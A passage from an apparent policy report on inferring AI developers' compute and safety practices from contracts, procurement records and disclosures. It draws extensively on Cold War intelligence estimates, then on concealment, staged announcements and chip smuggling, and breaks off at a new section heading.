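Security is the safety practice most likely to leave physical evidence. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a facility that could protect trained models from the most advanced government spies. The facility would divide its systems into strictly separated parts and connect them with data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. It would also restrict physical access, limit outside connections and keep its software unchanged.

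Some of these features could show up in records. A supplier would know about a large order for data diodes, and building plans or satellite images might show extra fences, guarded entrances or a hall set apart from the rest of a campus. But outsiders mostly can't see the separation between systems or the mathematical checking of critical components that RAND recommends. A fence also costs much less than the rest of the design, so a developer could put one up for show.

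RAND says developers could build such a facility now with proven technology. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions make it impractical for general use. Most commercial data centers will therefore lack these features, even if their owners take theft seriously. The design is meant for running finished models, so it may not protect a model during training.

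Even public security contracts are ambiguous. DSIT's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* (2024) records a purchase of penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a client's systems. It shows that the British institute planned to check its defenses, but not whether the testers got in or whether anyone fixed any weaknesses they found.

Higher security spending can also follow a security failure. METR (2026) increased its investment in security after attackers stole an access key in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. Without METR's own account, an analyst who saw the extra spending couldn't tell whether METR was unusually careful or was responding to these incidents.

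### Contracts compared with direct disclosure

A system card, the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests, addresses safety practice much more directly than a contract does. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview included the date of the model's first internal use, which no purchasing record contained. But system cards have a weakness, because the developer chooses what to include.

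A public report can also be more confident than the company's private view. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Outsiders learned of the difference because an evaluator had read both versions.

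Published audits can also omit important evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them.

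Legally required disclosures are harder for a company to distort, because false statements can bring penalties. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. These disclosures cover much of what an analyst would try to infer from evaluator contracts.

Contracts are still useful for checking the other sources. They can confirm that an evaluator exists, who pays it and when its work started, and a government buyer has little reason to flatter a developer. But contract records also need checking. The Contracts Finder (2024) notice for the British red-teaming contract listed the wrong supplier for almost two months.

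Finding no public contract with an outside evaluator is much weaker evidence about a developer's safety practices than finding one. Suppose that 20 percent of careful developers and 5 percent of careless ones leave such a contract. Finding one would quadruple the odds that a developer is careful. Finding none would multiply those odds by 80/95, or about 0.84, reducing them only slightly. These percentages are invented, but the imbalance appears whenever most developers of both kinds leave no record.

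A gap can have many innocent causes. The evaluator may work for free, the developer may do the testing itself, or a private company may have no duty to publish the contract. Small government contracts can also be missing from the main register. DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* appeared there only after the contract was changed, because its original value was below the publication threshold.

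A missing record means more when a developer has promised something that should leave one. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, and the following month Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR, SecureBio and Accenture. If a year had passed with no named evaluator and no published findings, outsiders would have had good reason to doubt the commitment.

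## What Cold War estimates got right and wrong

There are too few recent AI cases to show how often forecasts from purchasing records come true, but the Cold War offers a much longer record. For four decades, American intelligence agencies estimated Soviet military strength from shipments, factories, construction sites and prices, and historians can now compare many of their estimates with the real figures. The agencies became good at counting the weapons the Soviet Union already had but were much worse at forecasting what it would build next, sometimes predicting too much and sometimes too little.

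### Calcium orders and the first Soviet bomb

In December 1946 an engineer from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported in Berlin that the plant had begun shipping 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day to the Soviet Union. Chemists can use calcium to turn uranium compounds into uranium metal, which a nuclear reactor needs to make plutonium for bombs. Lowenhaupt, one of the American intelligence officers on the case, recounts the investigation that followed in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*.

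The officers first checked whether the calcium could have an ordinary use. By mid-January 1947 they had learned that the Soviet Union wanted 30 tons a month, and that the plant would have to distill the metal to make it pure enough. During the war the plant had made about 5 tons a month of less pure calcium for radio tubes. American companies made only 3 to 5 tons a year for non-nuclear customers. In late 1947 a laboratory in Iowa analyzed samples from Bitterfeld and found them pure enough for an American reactor. The main concern was boron, because even traces absorb the neutrons that keep a reactor running.

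A source with access to the company's records also documented that three rail cars of calcium left for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow, in July 1947. Carloads of uranium ore had gone to the same town, and a German uranium specialist was working there. A British agent at Bitterfeld later supplied monthly shipping figures that listed each box.

The calcium orders were very strong evidence of a nuclear program, which is rare for purchasing records. Hardly anyone except a reactor builder would want so much calcium of that purity. The analysts could also use the orders to estimate how much uranium the program could make. Thirty tons of raw calcium yields about 25 tons after distillation, enough to make 50 to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

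In June 1947 American analysts wrote that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. They dismissed this conclusion because they thought the Soviet Union had too little uranium, with 514 tons of oxide on hand and another 2,200 tons in the ground, which would last less than four years at 60 tons a month. They decided instead that the Soviet program was going badly.

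The ore figures were wrong. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces them to prewar geological surveys. By 1946 Soviet miners were working deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. The ore and calcium evidence continued to conflict. In mid-1949 the Soviet stock of distilled calcium was enough for 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the ore estimate allowed for 850 tons, or 1,320 at most.

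| Date of estimate | Forecast for the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the earliest |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most likely mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | The same |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. American analysts didn't know this at first, and the National Security Archive notes that they were still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date three days before President Truman announced the test in September. Outside experts did no better. The physicist Arthur Compton, who had directed a major part of the American bomb project, said in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviet Union had no bomb before 1970, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*

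The American timetable was an almost perfect guide to the earliest date for a Soviet bomb test, but analysts counted from the wrong starting date. The United States had taken 31 and a half months to get from its first reactor, in December 1942, to its first test, in July 1945. The analysts assumed that the Soviet program had, at best, started its first reactor by June 1947, which put the earliest test in January 1950. The first Soviet reactor had in fact started on December 25, 1946. Adding 31 and a half months to that date gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the actual test. Steury, however, argues that American experience was a poor timetable for the Soviet program, partly because Soviet scientists had help from spies and knew that a bomb was possible.

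The Bitterfeld orders contained a clue to when the new Soviet reactor had started. In November 1946, Soviet buyers sent the plant purity requirements based purely on theory. In February 1947, they replaced these with much more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt attributes the change to what Soviet scientists had learned from the reactor. At the time, he and his colleagues thought the scientists had only tested a small mock-up, and they dated the reactor's start at least six months too late.

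The most likely date, mid-1953, was a worse mistake. It depended on the supposed shortage of ore and on confidence that Western export controls were depriving the Soviet program of equipment. Lowenhaupt doubts that the controls caused much delay, and says they forced Soviet and allied industries to make more of the equipment themselves. He blames the neglect of the calcium evidence on hubris. Steury adds that the office responsible for the forecasts was busy with other questions. It wrote about 80 estimates from 1946 to 1949, and none was devoted to atomic energy.

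The calcium was a better guide to the program's eventual size than to its timing. The first Soviet production reactor had a power of 100 megawatts, only a fifth of what the analysts had inferred for two reactors, but by the mid-1950s total reactor power had reached perhaps 700 to 800 megawatts.

### The bomber gap

From 1955 to 1957, US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to build 700 to 800 heavy bombers that could reach the United States. The public fear that followed became known as the bomber gap. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* reports that the Soviet Union never had more than 150 of these bombers, plus about 50 used as refueling tankers.

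The analysts knew little about Soviet production, so they estimated what Soviet commanders would want and assumed the factories would supply it. The United States had built a large intercontinental bomber force, and they expected the Soviet Union to do the same. They also forecast in 1954 that the Soviet air force, which had never refueled a plane in flight, would have 850 refueling tankers by 1959, but it acquired about 70.

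Soviet factories did build many bombers, but these were medium bombers. US intelligence expected their number to level off at about 700 by 1958, but by 1960 there were more than twice as many. They could reach Europe and the American bases around the Soviet border, targets that mattered more to Soviet commanders than to American analysts. Total Soviet industrial capacity would therefore have been a poor guide to the threat to American cities, even if the analysts had known it exactly.

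The CIA at first accepted the Air Force's projections but corrected them by 1958, after its analysts studied Soviet aircraft factories with the help of photographs from U-2 spy planes. Evidence of actual production was far more useful than further argument about what Soviet commanders needed.

### The missile gap and the low forecasts that followed

A similar mistake followed with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. From 1954 to early 1957, US intelligence expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was nearly right. After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in the second half of 1957, analysts changed their forecast to 1958 or 1959, which was less accurate.

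The table compares several forecasts with the number of ICBM launchers that the Soviet Union actually had, using Garthoff's figures.

| Forecast made | For | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1961 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1964 | Up to 400 | 209 |
| June 1961 (Air Force dissent) | Mid-1965 | Up to 1,150 | 209 |
| October 1963 | Mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | Mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
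| October 1965 | Mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | Mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

The early forecasts were too high partly because the evidence was ambiguous. The Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had technical problems, while the Air Force thought testing had ended because the missile was ready and deployment had begun. Satellite photographs settled the question in 1961 by showing only a handful of missiles. Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better design.

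Caution also raised the forecasts, because many analysts believed that an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead the United States to buy more weapons than it needed. The Air Force, which had the most to gain from a larger American missile program, consistently gave the highest numbers. The Army and Navy gave lower numbers that were closer to the truth, but they were competing with the Air Force for money, so their estimates may also have reflected self-interest.

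Satellite images let analysts count existing missiles accurately and helped with short-term forecasts. In March 1963 analysts could see about 600 finished launchers for medium-range missiles and another 75 under construction. They predicted 700 to 750 by mid-1964, and the actual total was 709. Three years earlier, without such evidence, they had expected the force to stop at 250. But the images couldn't show launchers that weren't yet under construction, so longer forecasts still depended on judging Soviet intentions.

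For ICBMs, that judgment was wrong in the opposite direction. From 1963 the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and that a few hundred well-protected ones would do. Yet the United States, which also cared mainly about deterrence, was deploying more than 1,000. The analysts would have made a much better forecast in the 1960s if they had assumed that the Soviet Union would act like the United States, the same assumption that had produced the bomber gap.

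Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist, made these low forecasts famous in articles for *Foreign Policy* in 1974. He argued that American officials had spent much of the 1960s underestimating how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy, contrary to a widespread belief that the United States habitually exaggerated Soviet plans and so drove the arms race. The table supports him for the forecasts from 1963 to 1966, since even the highest figure in each was too low. But his result depends heavily on the years he chose, because forecasts from 1957 to 1961 tended to be too high. Garthoff, who once worked on CIA estimates, concludes that overestimates were more common across the whole Cold War and treats the ICBM forecasts of 1963 to 1968 as the notable exception.

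### Team B

By the mid-1970s the low forecasts had made some of the government's outside advisers suspicious of the CIA. In 1976 the agency's director, George Bush, let a panel of critics see the same secret data as the official analysts and write a competing estimate. The panel, known as Team B, concluded that the official estimates were too complacent and that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to win a nuclear war.

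Most of Team B's specific corrections were wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the real number was 235. It overestimated the accuracy of two large Soviet missiles, and it forecast a mobile defense against ballistic missiles that never appeared. US intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a new way to detect submarines, but Team B considered the lack of evidence ominous, which meant that no evidence could have lowered its estimate.

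The panel was also wrong about spending. It described an accelerating military buildup that economic problems would not restrain, but Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending.

Steven Rosen, a Harvard professor who commented on Garthoff's paper, accepts that Team B made mistakes but defends the exercise because he thinks it forced analysts to recognize that Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons differently from Americans. Another commentator, Richard Betts of Columbia University, regretted that the exercise ended without a full confrontation between the two views. Both make a reasonable case for having rival teams. But the organizers of Team B chose members who already thought the official estimates were too low, so the panel could test only for underestimates.

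The official estimates were also sometimes wrong. They underestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles in the early 1970s and overestimated it from 1977 to 1980. Garthoff thinks the second error may partly have been overcompensation for the first, although Soviet missile tests had also gone better than expected. From 1978 to 1985, even the lowest official forecast of Soviet warheads exceeded the number deployed.

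In 1982, CIA analysts discovered one cause of these overestimates. The forecast for each weapon looked reasonable by itself, but together the forecasts required a huge and very unlikely increase in spending. The analysts couldn't tell which programs Soviet leaders would cut. By 1986 they had a method that ran thousands of simulations to produce a more realistic total, but that year's official estimate did not explain the problem, even in a footnote.

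### Counting and pricing the Soviet military

The Soviet government published only one figure a year for defense spending, and almost no Western expert believed it, so the CIA made its own estimate. The CIA's *Methods for Estimating the Costs of Soviet Defense Activities* describes its method as of December 1976. Analysts listed the forces, equipment and activities they could identify, multiplied each quantity by a unit cost, and added up the results.

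The CIA estimated the cost of Soviet forces in both dollars and rubles. It used the dollar total, an estimate of what the United States would have spent to produce and operate the same forces, for comparison with American spending. It used the ruble total to estimate the burden on the Soviet economy. When the CIA had no ruble price for an item, it multiplied the dollar cost by an estimated ratio of ruble to dollar prices.

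An invented country shows how this works. Suppose that in one year it buys 50 missiles and 1,000 tanks and keeps 200,000 soldiers.

| Item | Quantity | US cost of each | Dollar total | Rubles per dollar | Ruble total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 50 | $10 million | $500 million | 0.4 | 200 million |
| Tanks | 1,000 | $500,000 | $500 million | 0.4 | 200 million |
| Soldiers | 200,000 | $10,000 | $2 billion | Not needed, pay is 1,000 rubles | 200 million |
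| Total | | | $3 billion | | 600 million |

If the country's economy produces 7.5 billion rubles a year, its military takes 8 percent of that. If a defector then brings a price list showing that missiles and tanks cost 1 ruble per dollar instead of 0.4, the missiles cost 500 million rubles in total, and so do the tanks. Total military spending rises to 1.2 billion rubles, and the military's share of the economy doubles to 16 percent. The country has no more weapons than before, and the dollar total doesn't change.

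The example also shows why the choice of currency matters. Soldiers account for two-thirds of the dollar total but only a third of the ruble total, because the dollar method values them at American pay rates. In the actual estimates, operating costs, including pay, made up over 65 percent of the dollar total and roughly 40 percent of the ruble total. Becker (1980), in *CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure*, points out that the Soviet effort looked larger relative to the American one in dollars than it would have in rubles, and urges the CIA to publish both comparisons.

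Some estimates were much more reliable than others. The CIA's sample covered about 95 percent of missile sites and airfields, but 5 percent or less of ground force facilities. Analysts could also count units correctly and still misjudge how many soldiers were in them. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his armed forces had 3,624,000 men, when the latest US estimate was 4,325,000. US intelligence reviewed its evidence and decided he was substantially correct. Its count of army divisions had been about right, but many divisions were far below full strength.

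Prices were even harder to find. The CIA had good ruble prices for ships because a Soviet publication gave a method for costing them. For missiles, it had a small sample of prices and extrapolated from the electronics industry. It was least confident in its estimates for research and development, which made up about a fifth of the ruble total. Research produces few objects to count, so analysts relied on the Soviet government's published spending figures.

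### The 1976 revision

In May 1976 the CIA announced that it had badly underestimated Soviet military spending in rubles. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, gives the old and new figures:

| | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970 | 29 billion rubles | 40–50 billion |
| Spending in 1975 | 34 billion rubles | 55–60 billion |
| Annual growth, 1970–1975 | 3 percent | 4–5 percent |
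| Share of the economy | Less than 8 percent | 11–13 percent |

Becker describes the change as a doubling, but Noren's figures for 1975 imply an increase of 62 to 76 percent, which is still a very large error. About 90 percent of the increase came from better information about prices and costs, not from the discovery of more weapons, so the CIA's assessment of the size and strength of Soviet forces hardly changed.

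The revision showed that Soviet industry was less efficient at making weapons than the CIA had thought, and that the country was giving up more to pay for them. Readers drew whatever conclusion suited them. Some critics of the Soviet Union took the higher figure as new proof that it was seeking military superiority. Representative Les Aspin argued that the Soviet Union would now find it much harder to expand its forces. Many people in Washington refused to believe that prices alone could explain so large a change.

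Becker warns more generally that one year's spending does not measure military strength. Spending mostly measures what a country is adding to its military, while strength also depends on the weapons it has already accumulated, how well its forces are trained and led, and much else.

### Slow to notice a change

The revised estimates soon got the trend wrong. CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) reported that spending grew 4 to 5 percent a year through 1976, and for several years the agency expected that pace to continue. In April 1981, a review that drew on more than 40 research projects concluded that Soviet spending would have to keep rising throughout the decade to pay for all the programs under way.

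In 1982 CIA analysts found that Soviet weapons purchases had barely grown since about 1976 and that total defense spending had grown only about 2 percent a year. Overestimating annual growth by two and a half percentage points is hard to notice in a single year, but after seven years it makes the estimated total about 18 percent too high.

According to Noren, senior CIA officials and the Defense Department strongly resisted the corrected figures because President Reagan was building up the American military. In February 1983, the journalist Fred Kaplan reported on the dispute in *Soviet arms budget stirs debate in US*. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had told Congress that Soviet military spending was rising by 5 percent a year. The CIA published its lower figures that year, and by 1986 both it and the Pentagon's own intelligence agency were reporting growth of 2 percent, according to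 the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*.

Soviet weapons purchases had stopped rising but remained very high, so the slowdown did not make the Soviet Union weak. The CIA told Congress that Soviet forces had received 1,100 ICBMs from 1977 through 1983.

The agencies were also slow to recognize the changes Mikhail Gorbachev made after taking power in 1985. In a joint estimate on December 1, 1988, they saw no clear sign of new Soviet thinking about security. Less than a week later, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. CIA analysts had suggested in June that there was a good chance of such cuts by the end of the decade. They based this partly on a public debate among Soviet officials and military experts, which they could not have learned about by counting tanks.

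The CIA sometimes predicted changes that didn't happen. In 1977 it forecast that Soviet oil production would peak by the early 1980s, at no more than 600 million tons a year, and then fall sharply. Production reached 616 million tons in 1983, dipped to 595 million in 1985 and recovered to 624 million in 1987. Noren judges that the CIA was right about the industry's underlying problems. But it underestimated the country's reserves and how readily Soviet leaders would move resources to new fields in Siberia.

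Long-run trends were easier to predict. In 1954 the CIA projected that the Soviet economy would grow by 4.2 or 5.2 percent a year until 1975, depending on how much it invested. The agency later estimated that actual growth was 5.1 percent. This comparison is somewhat favorable to the CIA because the agency made both the forecast and the measurement, but the higher projection was still close for a 21-year forecast.

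### Which errors carry over to AI

AI analysts are likely to repeat the mistake of treating capacity as intention, as the overestimates of Anthropic's training runs suggest. Chips are weaker evidence of intention than the Bitterfeld calcium was, because they have several uses, while pure calcium in that quantity had essentially one.

AI analysts can also be too quick to assume that one developer will behave like another. Few expected DeepSeek to match OpenAI's first reasoning model with far fewer chips. The Cold War cases suggest that such comparisons are still worth making. The American timetable predicted the Soviet bomb very well once the starting date was right, and considering the size of the American missile force would have improved the forecasts of the 1960s. Analysts can use a comparison with a competitor as one possible forecast, as long as they also work out what would happen if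 the competitor chose differently.

In the 1950s, analysts built worst-case caution into the estimates themselves, so readers who saw "up to 500" missiles couldn't tell how much of that number came from evidence and how much from fear. The same hedging is tempting for anyone who warns about AI, because a missed danger may seem far worse than a false alarm. An AI analyst can instead give a best estimate with a range and let the people who use it decide how much risk to accept.

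Institutional interests are at least as strong in AI as they were in the Pentagon. Developers want investors to believe in their growth, chip companies want to report strong demand, and research firms sell forecasts. One of the main sources on Anthropic's capacity was a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Safety organizations may also find it easier to raise money when the danger looks close. But unlike the Soviet Union, many of these companies publish audited accounts, and investors can lose money if they believe an exaggerated forecast. This gives outsiders more ways to check a claim, although investors can all make the same mistake.

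Anthropic has the chips for much larger runs than those behind most of its 2026 models. Now that it has disclosed how little compute those models used, an analyst could overcorrect by assuming that future runs will be small too. US intelligence made a similar mistake when it followed its inflated missile forecasts with ones that were far too low.

AI trends can also change faster than Cold War ones. The CIA took about six years to notice that Soviet weapons purchases had leveled off. At the current pace, the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by 84 points in that time, so an AI analyst needs to notice a change within months. Frequent model releases and benchmark results make this possible, whereas Cold War analysts sometimes waited decades to learn whether they had been right.

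Data center forecasts can make much the same error that CIA analysts found in 1982. Each announced campus may look plausible, but together they can require more chips, power equipment and electricians than are available. Forecasters can use packaging capacity and industry-wide chip production to limit their totals, as analysts could have used the Soviet budget to limit weapons estimates, but this won't show which projects will be late.

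Price errors matter more for AI contracts than they did for the CIA in 1976. The CIA knew roughly how many weapons the Soviet Union had but was wrong about what they cost, so correcting the prices did not change its count of the weapons. With a cloud contract such as Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, an analyst has to infer the number of chips from the payment, so an error in the price also makes the capacity estimate wrong.

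Some Cold War methods work better for AI because chips are commercial products with published sales figures, and analysts had no comparable source for Soviet missiles. But a commercial market also shortens the warning. The Soviet Union had to build factories and launch sites, which satellites could photograph over several years, while Anthropic rented an entire working data center within weeks.

The greatest difference is that counting missiles in their silos measures much of the threat, while counting a developer's chips doesn't reveal whether its researchers have found a better training method. In this respect a frontier model is more like the first Soviet bomb, whose date depended on scientific progress that outsiders couldn't see. The best clue to that progress was the new purity requirement of February 1947, which made sense once a reactor was working. A developer might leave a similar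 clue by suddenly ordering chips with much more memory, or a different kind of network to connect them, but it might also just be buying the latest product.

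## When the watched party hides or stages its purchases

Purchasing and contracting records are most trustworthy when the people who create them don't care who else reads them. The Soviet buyers who revised their calcium purity requirements in 1947 wanted usable calcium and were not trying to mislead American analysts. But a developer or government that knows outsiders are counting its chips may hide some purchases and show off others.

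A watched party can hide real purchases or facilities, which makes an observer's estimate of its capacity too low. It can also stage capacity by displaying or announcing more than it has, which makes the estimate too high. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957) draws a similar distinction between concealment, which is meant to keep an observer ignorant, and deception, which is meant to mislead. A party can do both at once, using a conspicuous project to draw attention away from a hidden one.

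A company may keep a contract private for ordinary commercial reasons, such as getting a better price for land or keeping its plans from a competitor, rather than to hide it from analysts. The resulting gaps in the records are similar for most projects, so an analyst can correct for them. If Epoch AI's database covers 46 percent of the world's operating AI compute, for example, the true total is roughly double what the database shows. Ordinary secrecy therefore mostly widens the range of an estimate. The same correction fails when a company deliberately conceals sites from analysts, because the hidden sites may be nothing like the visible ones.

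Concealment also makes an unsuccessful search less reassuring. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a developer has an undisclosed site. If a search would find 90 percent of such sites, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If developers actively hide their sites and the search would find only 30 percent of them, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 7 percent.

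### Soviet bombers and missiles on display

The best-known staged display of the Cold War took place over Moscow on Soviet Aviation Day in July 1955. In the usual account, ten heavy bombers flew past the reviewing stand, turned around out of sight and came back with eight more, so spectators counted 28. The CIA's *Soviet Aviation Show Off Plans* (1955) reports that before the show, Soviet engineers at a trade fair in Toronto called the American air display "obsolete" and told people to watch for "something new" in Moscow.

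The display probably gets too much credit for the bomber gap, because the US Air Force had already raised its forecast. *May Day* (1955), an outline for a National Security Council briefing on April 27, describes up to ten of the new jet bombers flying together in rehearsals for that year's parade. Until then, US intelligence had expected 50 in service by mid-1957. The Air Force reasoned that if ten were in the air at once, at least 17 existed. It concluded that production had started about a year earlier than it had thought, and calculated that Soviet factories would build 247 by the end of 1957. All but the ten real bombers in that figure came from assumptions about production.

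Staging misleads analysts most when they extrapolate in this way, because they multiply the exaggeration too. At the Air Force's ratio of 17 bombers in existence for every 10 seen, the 18 over Moscow in July would have implied a total of about 31, and a count of 28 would have implied about 48.

In 1957 the CIA and other agencies checked whether deception had inflated their estimates of Soviet heavy bombers. They started with a sighting that nobody could have faked: on April 26, 1956, competent observers had seen 22 bombers of one type and 12 of another in the air together. The agencies then assumed that the remaining evidence was false and compared what faking it would have taken with what the Soviet Union would have gained. Their estimate for July 1956 was about 80 bombers, so more than half of it rested on evidence that could have been faked. They still considered deliberate inflation unlikely,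 because the Soviet Union had passed up easy ways to push the estimate higher and the latest evidence had lowered it. An AI analyst can use the same procedure by separating data center halls that are visibly running from construction phases that a company has only announced.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, needed no hardware for his missile claims. In November 1959 he said that one factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. The Soviet Union had four launchers for intercontinental missiles in mid-1961, but the boast was hard to disprove because Khrushchev had not said that the 250 were intercontinental. The boast can't have caused the highest American forecast, of up to 500 by mid-1961, because that dated from December 1957. Like the air display, it supported something that many Americans already believed. The CIA had warned in its 1957 study that a successful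 hoax depends heavily on what its target is inclined to accept.

Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) treats the air display as a classic case of "deterrence on the cheap". The display may still have proved costly, since the United States responded to the supposed gap by expanding its own bomber force to more than 2,500 aircraft. A developer that exaggerates its computing capacity similarly risks prompting its competitors to buy more chips.

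### Announcements for investors, rivals and governments

AI companies have reasons to make their plans sound large. Investors may pay more for a share of a fast-growing company, competitors may decide they can't keep up, and governments may offer land, power or subsidies. The table compares some announcements with what outsiders could confirm.

| Announcement | Who might be impressed | What outsiders could confirm |
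|---|---|---|
| Stargate, $500 billion over four years (January 2025) | The US government, investors and rivals | The Abilene campus started operating by September 2025 |
| Data City, 5 gigawatts, with 300 megawatts due in 2026 | Investors and customers | No physical progress in satellite images |
| Meta's cluster of more than 100,000 H100s (October 2024) | Investors, rivals and job applicants | Llama 4 models that needed about three days of its capacity |
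| 39 data centers in western China with 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips | Local governments | Seven under construction or with contracts to supply computing |

None of these is necessarily staging. A builder can sincerely intend to finish a campus and then fail to find customers, power or money. Outsiders usually can't tell optimism from exaggeration, but they seldom need to when estimating capacity, because the correction is the same for both. An analyst can record what share of its announced capacity each company has built on time and apply that share to the company's next announcement.

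Doubts about an announcement can be self-interested too. When OpenAI and its partners presented Stargate at the White House, Elon Musk said they didn't have the money. Musk runs a competing developer, and he could know no better than other outsiders what investors would eventually provide. The Abilene campus shows that part of the plan was real, but it isn't enough to confirm the full $500 billion.

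### India's nuclear tests in 1998

India conducted five nuclear tests on May 11 and 13, 1998, and US intelligence did not anticipate the first ones. In December 1995, it had detected preparations at the same desert site in satellite photographs. The American ambassador showed Indian officials photographic evidence, and India did not test then.

Indian officials learned from that success what the satellites could detect, which made the next warning harder. In 1998 the engineers timed their work to avoid observation and left the site looking much as it had before. An analyst who judged the satellites by their performance in 1995 would have been too reassured by images that showed little activity.

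Indian politicians had been more open than the engineers. The Bharatiya Janata Party campaigned on a promise to make India a nuclear-armed state and took office in March, two months before the tests. A review led by David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, found that American officials had not taken the promise seriously enough, partly because they expected Indian leaders to weigh the consequences as American leaders would. In this case the public promise was a better guide than satellite images. A promise to do something unpopular abroad deserves more attention than a boast, although analysts discount promises because politicians often break them.

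### Data centers under other names

In the United States, companies often keep their names out of the early paperwork for a data center. In May 2018, officials in Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a company called Sharka LLC. Officials who had negotiated the deal knew Google was behind it but had agreed not to say so. The city identified Google two months later.

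This kind of secrecy hides only a building's owner. An analyst counting computing capacity in Texas could have included the Midlothian site from the start, but one counting Google's capacity would have missed it for at least two months, a short delay for a building that takes a year or more to finish. A more common error may be to count one site twice, under both the subsidiary's name and the parent's.

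The user of a site can stay secret much longer than its owner, so ordinary rental contracts can hinder warnings about a particular developer as much as deliberate concealment can.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the clearest case of concealment in the chip market, because both seller and buyer have strong reasons to keep it out of the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total compute and close to what SpaceXAI was using at the time.

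Epoch AI estimated the quantity from two directions and then combined the results:

| Approach | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legitimate channels | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Chips on sale inside China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The first approach starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of that. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of them in China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to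 China or somewhere else, so Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none reached China.

Epoch AI then has to guess what share of smuggling is detected. Its median guess is 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This guess affects the total more than any of the cases does. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, a detection rate of 25 percent implies a total of 600,000, while 80 percent implies about 190,000 and 10 percent implies 1.5 million.

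The second approach multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It raises the result to allow for buyers who arrange their own imports, which reporters are less likely to discover.

Even the low end of the combined range is more than ten times the 25,000 restricted chips that US officials thought were in China in mid-2025. Some of the difference comes from including later shipments and converting stronger chips to H100-equivalents, but the official figure was probably much too low. The plan for 115,000 Nvidia chips in western China was therefore more plausible than it seemed at the time.

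Smuggling distorts estimates of who owns AI chips and where they are, but not estimates of worldwide sales, because Nvidia's revenue includes the diverted chips. Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025. The median estimate of smuggling would add about 3 percentage points.

Much less is known about who uses the chips. Sellers have described orders of 200 or 300, and one of 2,000, which suggests that the chips are spread among many buyers. But a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 22,000 H100s, or about 3 percent of the median estimate, so one well-connected developer could have obtained enough without noticeably changing the total. The estimate also came out four months after the period it covers, too late to warn of a model trained on those chips in 2025.

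### How small a site can outsiders find?

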